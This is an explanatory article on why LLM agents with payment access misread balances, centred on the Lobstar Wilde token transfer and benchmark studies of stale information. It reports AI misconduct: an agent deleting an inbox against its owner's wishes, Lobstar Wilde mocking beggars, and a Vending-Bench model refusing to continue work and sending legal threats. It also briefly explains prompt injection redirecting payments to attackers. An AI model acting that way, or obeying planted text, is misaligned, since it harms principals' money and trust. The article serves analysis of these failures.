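# How LLM agents misjudge their balance and send money by mistake

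## How does an LLM agent hold and spend money?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces more text. An LLM agent combines a language model with ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds the results back to it. Some agents can make payments because people and companies have connected them to cryptocurrency wallets, payment cards and bank accounts. Some have sent sums that neither the agents nor their owners meant to send, with no attacker involved. An agent's principal is the person or company whose money it spends.

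*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this field, defines an "autonomous financial agent" more narrowly, as one that keeps assets or payment instruments over time, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. It grades autonomy from Level 0, where the agent only gives advice, to Level 3, where people set goals and constraints and the agent does the rest. The survey is mostly about attackers, but agents' honest errors arise in the ordinary steps of a payment.

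### One payment through the loop

The model cannot move money itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only outputs a structured request, called a tool call, which other software then runs. The request names an operation and gives details such as an amount and a recipient.

Suppose a principal tells an agent to pay a designer 20 USDC for a logo, and the account holds 150 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one US dollar.

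1. The software sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the principal's message.
2. The model outputs a tool call that asks for the USDC balance.
3. The software queries the account and adds the answer to the conversation as text.
4. The software sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs a second tool call: transfer 20 USDC to the designer's address.
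5. The software checks the request against any rules the developer has set, builds a transaction in the form the payment network expects, signs it and submits it.
6. The network returns a receipt or an error. The software adds this to the conversation too, and the model writes a closing message to the principal.

The model's only information about the account is the text from step 3. The "150" in that text stays in the conversation unchanged, even if the account balance later changes. The signing software in step 5 can check that a request is well formed and that the agent has authority to make it, but not whether 20 was the right number, unless somebody has built a check for that. Developers can put such a check in a "hook", which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes as their own code that runs before a tool does and can block it. If the hook blocks the tool, the model receives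 a rejection message instead of a result.

A model can put several tool calls into one output. If it requests the balance and a transfer together, it writes the transfer amount before the software returns the balance, so the amount cannot depend on that balance.

### Context, sessions and memory

The context window is the text available to a model when it produces its next output. As Anthropic explains, instructions, tool descriptions, messages, tool calls and their results accumulate there while the agent works. Within a session, which is one continuous conversation record, a balance from an hour ago can still be in the context window. A new session starts without it, although some software can resume an old session with its contents restored.

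A new session can begin without the principal asking for one. The *Session management deep dive* for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, lists several triggers: a command from the user, an idle period if the owner has configured one, and a daily reset, which by default takes effect with the first message after 4:00 a.m. The old transcript may remain on disk, but it is not in the model's context unless something loads it.

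Long sessions run into a different limit, since the context window has a fixed size. Compaction frees space by replacing older parts of the session with a summary. OpenClaw triggers it when the text in use exceeds the window minus a reserve. With a window of 200,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) and a reserve of 20,000, compaction would start after 180,000. Recent messages stay intact, but Anthropic warns that the summary can lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. For example, if the principal wrote "Never pay a new supplier more than 50 dollars" only once, in the first message, the summary might omit it.

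The usual remedy is a memory file, a text file on disk that the software loads into the context window at the start of each session. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw: the conversation, the files, and a search index that finds passages in the files by meaning. Before automatic compaction, OpenClaw can also run a "memory flush", a silent turn that prompts the model to write important facts to disk. A fact that the model never wrote down, such as how many tokens a wallet already held, can therefore be lost while the agent's instructions and habits remain. This happened to pashpashpash's agent, Lobstar Wilde, before it gave away its whole holding of one token.

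Splitting work between agents creates a similar gap. In Anthropic's software, the main agent can start a subagent for a subtask. The subagent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, so the main agent receives what the subagent learned about an account only if that response includes it.

### Forms of spending authority

An agent needs some power to make a payment network act, and there are three common arrangements.

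The most direct way for an agent to hold money is with a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign transactions on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The network accepts a transaction if the signature matches the account. For a simple account, whoever controls the key can move everything in it. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw as an example of agents that control keys directly or hold delegated authority to sign. A provider can also keep the key on the agent's behalf. With *Agentic Wallet CLI*, a command-line wallet from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the agent logs in with a one-time code from an email and sends payment commands, while the keys stay on Coinbase's systems. The owner can cap spending per session and per transaction. The agent can't leak a key it doesn't have, but it can still send the wrong amount if that amount is under the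 caps.

The second arrangement is a delegated credential, which lets the agent charge or debit an account that belongs to the principal. The crudest version is a raw card number. Rain, a payments company that sells a rival product, says a raw number works as a standing permission with no limit on its use (apart from the card's own credit limit), according to The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments*. A substitute card number narrows that permission. OpenAI began rolling out such a scheme to some US subscribers in November 2026, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) it promises a security check for every purchase. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute number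 with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. Because a person confirms each purchase, Mao and colleagues would class this as a "co-pilot system" rather than an autonomous agent. That may change, since OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

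With a capped allowance, the principal moves a fixed sum into a separate account and the agent can spend only that. In Rain's version, according to The Paypers, the agent pays with a virtual card that Rain issues for a single task, with the amount, merchant and expiry fixed in advance. The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* describes a similar product in which the agent has its own bank account number, debit card and stablecoin wallets, separate from the user's. Keeping the money separate limits the loss, but the agent is just as able to misjudge its balance.

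### Taking a payment back

Mistaken payments are easiest to correct when they are made by card. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and the bank can sometimes recover the money from the merchant. ChatGPT Wallet keeps these protections for "eligible disputes", such as a claim over defective items, according to The Paypers. This example does not establish whether a dispute over a wrong amount qualifies if the user looked at the amount and approved it.

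In a bank transfer, the payer's bank sends money to the recipient's bank. The payer's bank may be able to stop a slow transfer before it settles. After that, it can ask for the money back, but whether it succeeds often depends on whether the recipient cooperates and the money is still in the account. Instant transfers leave very little time to do either.

Blockchain payments are the hardest to undo. Once the network has confirmed an ordinary transfer, the sender cannot cancel it or appeal to a bank, and normally gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. One limited exception is on the Solana blockchain, where a token can have a "freeze authority", which Solana's documentation describes as an account with the power to stop tokens in someone's account from moving. Freezing may stop a recipient from selling tokens that arrived by mistake, but it does not return them to the sender.

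Rain's vault holds stablecoins, which the agent can spend by card or send to a bank account. The chance of reversing a payment therefore depends on which method the agent used, rather than on where it kept the money.

### Base units and decimals

Payment software generally records money as a whole number of base units, the smallest units of an asset that it recognises, because computers can introduce small rounding errors when they handle fractions. The base unit for US dollars is usually the cent, so $19.99 becomes 1,999. For SOL, Solana's native currency, it is the lamport, and 1 SOL is 1,000,000,000 lamports.

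The number of decimal places differs from asset to asset. Coinbase's service for looking up Solana balances returns an amount in base units and a number of decimals, N. Dividing the amount by 10^N gives the familiar figure. SOL has nine decimals, while USDC and many other tokens have six. Streamflow's programming guide, *Token Amounts & BN Conversions*, gives the example of 1,000,000,000 base units, which is 1 SOL but 1,000 USDC. On Solana, each token's decimals are stored in its "mint account", the record that defines the token, so software has to look them up rather than assume them.

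Tools also differ in the units they use. A tutorial from MLH, which runs programming events for students, explains that Solana's standard balance request returns amounts in lamports (billionths of a SOL), so the result for an account with 2 SOL is 2000000000. The transfer field also takes lamports, so a programmer who enters 1 sends one lamport, not one SOL. The example commands for Coinbase's agent wallet use ordinary units, so "send 1" sends one USDC. An agent that reads a balance through one tool and pays through another may have to convert units to make a single payment.

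### Four quantities to keep apart

A payment error is easier to diagnose if you separate four things: what the principal wanted, what the agent meant, what the agent believed it held, and what the software sent. Here, what the agent "meant" is the payment described in the model's own text, and what it "believed" it held is the balance figure its output relied on, together with how it interpreted that figure. Both words are shorthand and imply nothing about whether the agent has a mind.

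These leave evidence in different places. The principal's wish is in the instruction or in an approval record, such as the one ChatGPT Wallet creates for each purchase. The account's ledger shows what the software sent. The only evidence of the other two is the session transcript, which can contain little detail, since a model may output a transfer call without explaining how it arrived at the amount.

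The designer's payment can go wrong in several ways. The account holds 150 USDC in every row, and all amounts are in USDC.

| Case | Principal wanted | Agent meant | Agent believed it held | Software sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment | 20 to the designer | 20 to the designer | 150 | 20 to the designer |
| Unintended transfer, wrong unit | 20 to the designer | 20 to the designer | 150 | 0.00002 to the designer |
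| Unintended transfer, misread balance | To pass on the 20 a client had just paid in | To pass on the client's payment | 150, all of it from the client | 150 to the designer |
| Bad purchase | 20 for a usable logo | 20 for a usable logo | 150 | 20 to the designer, whose logo is unusable |
| Prompt injection | 20 to the designer | 20 to an address the attacker supplied | 150 | 20 to the attacker |
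| Theft of the key | No payment | No payment | 150 | 150 to the thief |

An unintended transfer is a payment whose asset, amount, recipient or number of repetitions differs from what the agent or its principal meant. In the wrong-unit case, the transfer tool expected base units and the model supplied 20. The misread balance is harder to detect because the tool call and the transaction both contain 150. The agent mistook that figure for the amount of the client's payment.

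In a bad purchase, the right sum goes to the right recipient, and the complaint is about what was received in return. This can be hard to distinguish from an unintended transfer. An agent that has discretion over price and pays too much has made a bad purchase. But if the principal had set a price ceiling and compaction removed it from the context window, the same overpayment is an unintended transfer, because the principal did not mean to pay that amount. Visa's Jack Forestell allowed for this kind of problem when he told Fortune (2026) that the buyer's intent and the merchant's processing could both be right and yet "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

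In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants text, for example on a web page or in an email, that the model treats as an instruction. The software signs and sends the resulting payment as it would a legitimate one, so an investigator may not be able to tell an injection from a mistaken recipient by the ledger alone and needs the transcript. A stranger's open request for money is not an injection if the principal has left the agent free to grant it. If the agent agrees to give 4 SOL but miscalculates and sends a hundred times as much, the excess is an unintended transfer. A thief who has stolen the key can bypass the model and sign the transaction directly.

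## What happened in the Lobstar Wilde transfer?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, an LLM agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger on X who had asked it for 4 SOL, then worth about $320. The agent's principal was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash. In his post-mortem, Pash attributed the transfer to a lost session and a misread balance. An X user called Branch had already suggested a different cause, a thousandfold error in decimal places, and some news outlets reported that guess as fact.

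### The wallet, the token and the habit

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw for weeks without giving it money or contact with anyone but himself. He then gave it a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading software. Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. His publicly stated goal was for it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, according to HodlFM (2026), and he posted that he had told the agent to "make no mistakes". ITC.ua quotes him advising other developers to leave out guardrails and work on the agent's personality and desires.

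Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. They directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the wallet about 5% of all the tokens for free. DexPaprika's *Lobstar/SOL Pool* dates a trading pool for a token of that name to 20 February. Bitquery's *Lobstar Token on Solana* puts the total supply at about 1 billion, so 5% would be about 50 million tokens.

After reading Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about squandering surplus wealth, the agent began giving LOBSTAR to people who begged in the replies to its posts. Each time, it bought a few hundred dollars' worth, sent the tokens to the beggar and reposted the plea with a mocking comment. Pash does not explain why the agent bought tokens when it already held millions. Because the size of each gift depended on the latest purchase, the agent had to know how many tokens it had just bought.

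### The crash and the new session

On the morning of the transfer, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. The model provider was rejecting every request before the model could process it, because one message in the conversation contained a tool call whose name exceeded the 200-character limit. Each new request included that message along with the rest of the conversation. Pash does not know how such a long name got there. He was running an older version of OpenClaw and believes a later one fixed the fault.

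Other users have reported similar failures. In a support thread on Answer Overflow, a user of Clawdbot (OpenClaw's earlier name) describes an 83-character identifier that exceeded the 40-character limit, after which the agent returned only the error. SynapseAI reproduces a bug report in which malformed tool identifiers prevent an OpenClaw session from loading. These cases involve identifiers rather than tool names and cannot confirm what happened on Pash's machine, but they make his description of the crash believable.

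Pash first tried compaction. It failed with the same error, because the model has to read the old messages to summarise them, and the provider rejected those messages. He then started a new session.

Pash describes what this did to each of OpenClaw's three layers of memory:

- The conversation was gone from the model's context window.
- The memory files survived. They told the model about its personality, its tools and its longer-term notes, but the agent had never written down that it held 52 million tokens.
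- The search index covers those same files, so it could not turn up the holding either.

OpenClaw's memory flush is supposed to save facts of this kind, but it runs only when the context window is nearly full. This session crashed for a different reason, and crashes did not trigger a flush.

Pash then told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. Within minutes it had recovered its habit of buying tokens for beggars and mocking them, but not the fact that its wallet already held a fortune in the same token.

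Pash's account of what the agent read is slightly inconsistent. In the narrative part, he sends it to their chats on Telegram, a messaging service, but in the technical part it reads transcripts of old sessions. A full transcript would normally include the result of every balance check, so if the agent had access to one, it may have had the missing fact and failed partly by overlooking it. Telegram chats would probably have contained much less about the wallet. Pash's remark that the knowledge existed only in a session the agent could no longer load fits the Telegram version better.

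### The purchase and the transfer

The next request for money came from an X user called "treasure David". He wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment, and he gave a Solana address.

According to Pash, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance, which was about 52 million tokens. It mistook that balance for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, gives the exact amount as 52,439,283 tokens and the time as 16:32 UTC.

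The $300 purchase can have supplied only a tiny part of the 52 million tokens. Published valuations of the transfer imply a price of $0.0048 to $0.0084 per token, so $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 to 63,000 tokens. The balance just before the purchase must therefore already have been about 52 million. If that balance had been exactly 5% of the supply, about 2.4 million tokens would be unexplained, far more than the purchase could have added, but the 5% figure may be rounded.

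### The decimal explanation

Branch guessed that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many. In the post that HodlFM reproduces, he wrote that LOBSTAR has six decimals and USDC has nine. He was wrong about USDC, but SOL has nine, so his explanation is still possible if the software confused LOBSTAR with SOL. Cyberscope lists Lobstar with six decimals, but its entry shows no token address, so it could be for a different token with the same name.

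Suppose the software was meant to send 52,439.283 LOBSTAR but used nine decimals instead of the token's actual six. It would multiply by 10^9 and request 52,439,283,000,000 base units. Solana would apply six decimals and move 52,439,283 tokens. The transfer would be too large by a factor of 10^(9−6), or 1,000, which matches the direction of the actual error.

Branch also wrote that the agent had sent the "RAW amount", and ForkLog (2026) describes his theory as a misreading of a raw response from a program. That would be a different error, confusing base units with whole tokens, which multiplies the amount by a million for a token with six decimals. A gift of 52,439 tokens would have become a request for 52 billion, more than fifty times the supply. Only the mix-up between six and nine decimals produces the right factor.

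The price is plausible too. If 52,439 tokens were worth 4 SOL, one token cost $0.0061 at Pash's figure of $320 for 4 SOL, or $0.0070 at Branch's figure of $366. Both prices are within the range implied by the published valuations. This is weak support, though, because 52,439 is just the amount sent divided by 1,000, not a figure from any record of what the agent intended. Dividing any holding worth roughly $320,000 by 1,000 would also give an amount worth about 4 SOL.

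The bigger problem for the decimal theory is that the agent apparently sent its whole holding. A thousandfold error would empty the wallet only if the intended gift happened to be exactly one thousandth of the balance. With an intended gift of 40,000 tokens, the agent would have sent 40 million and kept about 12 million. With 60,000, it would have tried to send 60 million, more than it had, and the network would have rejected the transfer. Pash's account doesn't require this coincidence, because in it the agent sent the balance it had just read.

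| | Misread balance (Pash) | Decimal error (Branch) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the agent meant to send | 52,439,283, which it believed it had just bought | About 52,439 |
| Price per token if that gift was worth $320 | $0.0000061 | $0.0061 |
| Reason the amount equals the whole holding | The agent sent the balance it had read | Coincidence |
| Purchase just before the transfer | Required | Not required |

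The price row is some evidence against Pash's version. A $300 purchase would have bought 52 million tokens only if LOBSTAR had cost about a thousandth of its market price. An agent that had just traded the token could have noticed this, and a purchase receipt would normally show the number of tokens bought. Pash does not say what the purchase tool returned.

One variant of the decimal theory avoids the coincidence. ITC.ua mentions a user's suggestion that the software interpreted millions of tokens as thousands when it handled a response. A balance tool that assumed nine decimals would have reported 52,439 tokens, which looks much like a $320 purchase. If the agent then sent "52,439" through a transfer tool with the same fault, it would have emptied the wallet. The agent would still have mistaken its total for its latest purchase, as Pash says it did. But he also says that the agent saw 52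 million, which rules this variant out if he is right. The fault would also have to have affected only this transfer, because the same tools would have multiplied other gifts by a thousand. The agent had already made gifts of a few hundred dollars without emptying the wallet, and ForkLog reports that it later sent users LOBSTAR worth $500 for completing small tasks.

Some accounts combine the two explanations. Chloe lists them as two failures in the same incident, and MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) attributes the transfer to both a session reset and misread decimals. But if the agent believed it had bought 52 million tokens and meant to send them all, then it sent the amount it intended and there was no decimal error. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* states as fact that the agent intended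 to send 52,439 tokens, although that figure comes from Branch's guess.

Solana's public ledger could settle much of this, because it records whether the wallet held any LOBSTAR after the transfer and whether a purchase of about 4 SOL came just before it. The press accounts give neither detail. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) comes closest, reporting that blockchain records show the full balance leaving in one transfer. However, the article does not identify the transaction, and a note at the end says that ChatGPT refined the text. The agent's post on X also described the transfer as its "entire holdings". If that is true, Pash's explanation is much more likely than the alternative.

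### What the tokens were worth

Reports put the loss at anything from $250,000 to $450,000. They all describe the same tokens at different prices.

| Value of 52,439,283 tokens | Price per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $0.0048 | ForkLog and ITC.ua, for the moment of transfer |
| $441,788 | $0.0084 | The transaction that the agent linked to on X |
| $450,000 | $0.0086 | Pash's rounded figure |
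| About $576,000 | $0.0110 | The market price the next morning |
| About $40,000 | $0.0008 on average | The recipient's sale |

The next morning's price comes from Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, which also gives the $441,788 figure.

Sources disagree about how much the tokens were worth at the time of the transfer. HodlFM says about $441,788. ITC.ua says they were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and rose to $442,000 after the story spread. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* also gives the lower figure, and the agent referred to "a quarter million dollars" in its post about the mistake. The lower figure is probably right. A website that displays blockchain transactions may calculate the dollar value from the price when somebody opens the page, which would explain how a later,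 higher value became attached to the transfer.

Nobody could have sold the whole holding at any of these prices. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and received around $40,000. Le puts the proceeds at about $50,000.

The gap arises because sellers of such tokens usually trade with a pool, a shared reserve of the token and SOL. Under the most common pricing rule, the product of the two quantities stays constant. If a pool holds x tokens and SOL worth y dollars, someone who sells d tokens at once receives y × d / (x + d) dollars, before fees. The payout cannot exceed y dollars, however many tokens they sell.

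Bitquery lists a later state of the main pool, when it held 69 million tokens and SOL worth about $122,000. At the quoted price of $0.00177, 52.4 million tokens were then worth about $93,000 on paper, but selling them all at once would have raised about $53,000 if the pool followed this rule. In February the quoted price was several times higher, yet the sale raised less, which suggests that the pools held even less SOL then. HodlFM posted that the value of the entire LOBSTAR supply fell to around $600,000 during the sell-off before recovering to more than $8 million. The low works out at $0.0006 per token, not far below the recipient's average price.

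The recipient may not have kept much of the money. MEXC reports that he put a large part of it into a new token named after himself, which collapsed within minutes and left him with a few thousand dollars.

The $450,000 figure overstates how much spendable money Pash lost, because the market was too thin for him to have sold the tokens for that much that morning. The attention also brought in trading fees, and Pash said the wallet held more than $300,000 at the end of the day. But the fees came from a burst of publicity that no principal could plan on.

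### What rests on Pash's word

The amount, the recipient and the sale are public record. Pash is the only source for what happened inside the agent, including the crash, the new session, the rebuilt habit, and the order in which the agent bought tokens and checked its balance. His post-mortem quotes the error message but does not include the transcript around the transfer. He writes that the agent "assumed" the 52 million tokens were its purchase, but readers can't tell whether the model wrote this at the time or Pash inferred it afterwards.

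The agent's own comments do little to explain the transfer. It posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", but the request was for 4 SOL, and Pash says the agent spent about $300. The model may have been joking, or may have produced a plausible story afterwards.

Pash also stood to gain from the attention, since trading in LOBSTAR paid fees into his agent's wallet. Godbole reports that some X users called the transfer a publicity stunt. HodlFM found no public confirmation of this. The transfer record alone cannot rule out a stunt, because a staged gift would look the same on the ledger as a real mistake.

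Several reports say instead that the agent failed to understand a joke. Infobae says a user tested the system with a made-up message, and faults the agent for not noticing that it made no sense. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an incident entry labeled "AI generated", says the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation. Chloe treats the plea partly as social engineering, which means manipulating the victim rather than the software.

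None of this matches the post-mortem, in which Pash says the agent picked out David as a new beggar to toy with. The agent replied publicly that it would laugh if the uncle died. It gave money to people like him for entertainment, whether or not their stories were true. It also understood the size of the request, since it bought roughly the amount David had asked for. If Pash's account is right, a sincere plea for 4 SOL would have led to the same transfer.

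## Why does an agent act on an out-of-date balance?

A balance in the context window records a past observation, and nothing updates it when money comes in or goes out. A stale balance is one that was true when the agent read it and has since changed. The correct figure at the moment of payment is:

current balance = balance when read + money in since then − money out since then

An agent that relies on the old figure is assuming that the last two terms are zero or cancel out.

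This assumption does no harm when the amount of the payment is fixed and the account can cover it. An agent told to pay a designer 20 USDC sends 20 whether it believes it holds 150 or 120. But suppose the principal wants to keep 100 USDC in the account and move the rest to savings. The agent reads 150 and calculates that it should send 50. If a subscription charge takes 30 out of the account before the transfer, the right amount falls to 20. The agent still sends 50, leaving 70 in the account. The transfer is unintended even though the agent read the balance correctly and made no arithmetic error.

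### Time between reading and paying

Unless the software adds timestamps, a balance from ten seconds ago and a balance from last night look the same in the context window. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell when they need to look something up again. Its 76 scenarios ranged from archival records, which hardly change, to stock markets, which can change within seconds. These scenarios were the basis for 1,864 conversations, each with an earlier tool result and a new user question at the end. Each conversation had three versions, which differed only in how much time passed before that question.

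Human annotators judged whether the agent should answer from what it already had or call a tool again. The researchers dropped the cases on which annotators were unsure, which left 3,016. They then scored each model by averaging two percentages:

score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the model called + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not call)

Without timestamps, the models did about as well as random guessing, which gives 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Prompting the models to take time into account did little for most of them, while extra training on such cases looked more promising.

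The score penalizes an unnecessary check as heavily as a missed one. An agent that called the tool every time would score only 50%, even though that would be a good habit for payments, where an extra balance request usually takes very little time or money. So the experiment is good evidence that the models of 2025 were poor at judging when information had expired, but it doesn't measure how often they would pay from a stale balance.

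### Changes that never reach the conversation

An agent can know how much time has passed without knowing what happened to the account. It can allow for a fixed monthly fee if it knows the amount and the date, but it can't work out that a customer has paid an invoice or that the principal has bought lunch with the same card. Unless some software reports these changes, nothing in the text the model receives shows that they happened.

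Shared accounts make this worse. Suppose two agents are both told to keep 100 USDC in an account and move the rest to savings. Both read a balance of 150, and both send 50. The account has enough for both payments, so the network accepts them, leaving 50. Each agent's reading was correct and perhaps less than a second old. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which two processes act. Timestamps don't help here because the second agent's figure went out of date between reading and paying.

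A subagent's payments also make the main agent's figure stale, and it stays that way unless the subagent reports them.

### New information that the agent has but does not use

A model sometimes relies on an old fact even when its context window contains evidence that the fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 tests of this kind about everyday life. In one example, a user talks about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The model has to infer that the cycling has stopped. Similarly, a message that the rent has gone out makes the old balance wrong without giving the new one.

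The researchers placed the two statements among up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and asked three kinds of question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct when the new statement concerns the same fact | Correct when the change follows indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
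| Built on the old fact | The user cycles every day, so what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% | 14% |
| A task affected by the change | How should the user get to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

The other models did much worse. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 15.7% overall.

The middle row is the most worrying for payments, because a principal's instruction can contain a stale balance. If the principal writes "Send the supplier the 150 we have" after the rent has gone out, a model that could correctly answer a direct question about the rent might still try to send 150. However, these tests concern personal circumstances rather than money, and the models had no account to query. An agent that uses a balance tool can find the answer more easily.

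Separate memory software, which stores facts from past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant, did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues closely examined LightMem, the best of the existing systems they tested. When new information arrived, LightMem's search found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but the software flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. The old version then stayed in memory alongside the new one. On tasks affected by a change, the answer was wrong 78.6% of the time even when LightMem had retrieved the new information.

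The researchers also built a prototype that decides which older entries each new fact makes obsolete when it arrives. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smaller on practical tasks, where it scored 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change. The researchers evaluated their own system on their own test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

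*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In its hardest tasks, one memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 trials, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. When tasks required several facts at once, even agents with a clean, complete transcript ignored up to half of the facts they held. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model may not use an up-to-date balance even when it has one.

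### What a crash or compaction removes

When a crash forces a new session, the agent loses every balance it had read but not saved. Lobstar Wilde lost the record of its existing tokens this way, although the balance it read afterwards was up to date.

Compaction is harder to notice because the agent keeps working. The summary may leave out the balance, in which case the model at least has a reason to request it again. It is worse if the summary keeps the figure but omits when it was recorded and what payment was still to come. For example, "At 9:05, before the rent payment, the wallet held 150 USDC" might become "The wallet holds 150 USDC," which gives the model no sign that the figure is old.

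If compaction drops an instruction instead, the agent may have the correct balance and still make a payment that the principal had ruled out. A lost instruction can do damage outside finance too. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, the director of alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab had to scramble to stop an agent that was deleting her email against her wishes. By calling it a "rookie mistake", she put the blame on how a person set up or supervised the agent, but her comment alone doesn't establish that compaction removed an instruction.

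### Notes that record habits but not holdings

A balance saved in a memory file is out of date after the next payment. An agent needs to write down a habit such as "give tokens to people who beg" only once, because it stays true until somebody changes it. An agent that saves only lasting facts therefore keeps its habits but loses track of its balance, as Lobstar Wilde did.

Writing the balance down creates the opposite risk, because a note that reads "Wallet: 150 USDC" looks current every time the software loads it. Adding the date and source, as in "150 USDC at 9:05 on 3 March, from the balance tool," makes the note usable as a record of a past balance. It then shows how old the figure is, though Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the model may not draw the right conclusion from this.

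How an agent takes notes also matters. *When Does Memory Help?* tested memory systems by adding stale records to the material they extract facts from. A system that used fixed text patterns to extract facts showed little harm, at most 0.05, because the patterns rejected many of the stale records. When a language model extracted the facts instead, it accepted those records and the measured harm rose to 0.20, although the increase did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A hybrid memory system did show significant harm, at 0.25.

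### Expected events recorded as if they had happened

An agent can also create a false record itself by treating a planned event as a completed one. It writes "The client will pay on Tuesday", then changes this to "The client has paid" when Tuesday arrives. The clearest examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The models tested are now old, but the logs show the error step by step.

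The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock from suppliers by email and used a subagent for physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. It could check its bank balance at any time. The model's context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent could save notes and read them back. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

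Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock, averaged $2,218, though it sold nothing in its worst run. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.

Most breakdowns began on the expected delivery date of an order the supplier had confirmed. The agent assumed in the morning that the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. It told the subagent to stock the machine, and the subagent reported an error because the goods were not there. Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem, but the agent looked for a larger cause instead.

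In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, this went a long way:

1. The model took its orders as delivered and failed to stock the machine.
2. It misremembered the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. The real condition was ten days without paying the fee.
3. It announced that it had closed the business, which the simulation gave it no way to do.
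4. The $2 fee kept leaving the account. The model treated this as theft and tried to report it to the FBI.
5. It refused to continue, on the grounds that the business no longer existed.

One of the model's last messages listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". These add up to the original $500, so the model had its balance right. It was wrong about what had happened to the business, and another balance check would only have returned a figure it already had and was misinterpreting.

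Gemini 1.5 Pro made a simpler error when it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, though it still had about half of its starting money. Checking the account would have corrected this. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was the closest to acting on an out-of-date balance. It checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and kept using the result. It sent the supplier increasingly wild legal threats and demanded a refund of $272.50 for goods that were already in its storage.

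One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages in which it did nothing useful. The model noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried restocking again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. They compared the average day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, which is almost no relationship. In a separate trial with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse. They concluded that growing input length could not fully explain the breakdowns.

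However, the correlation rests on nine averages and depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, it rises to 0.81. Even this higher figure would not prove that full memory causes failure, since a model that sends fewer messages per simulated day takes longer both to fill its memory and to use up its 2,000 messages. Forgetting could still cause a breakdown long after the memory fills, because each new message pushes out an old one and the agent can lose a particular fact weeks later.

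Sonnet wrote long daily summaries that included its stock, but it never reread them, so they did not help it either.

### How newer models do

Andon Labs, which made the simulation, has since released a harder version called Vending-Bench 2. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it lasts a simulated year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. An agent's score is its final account balance, averaged over five runs.

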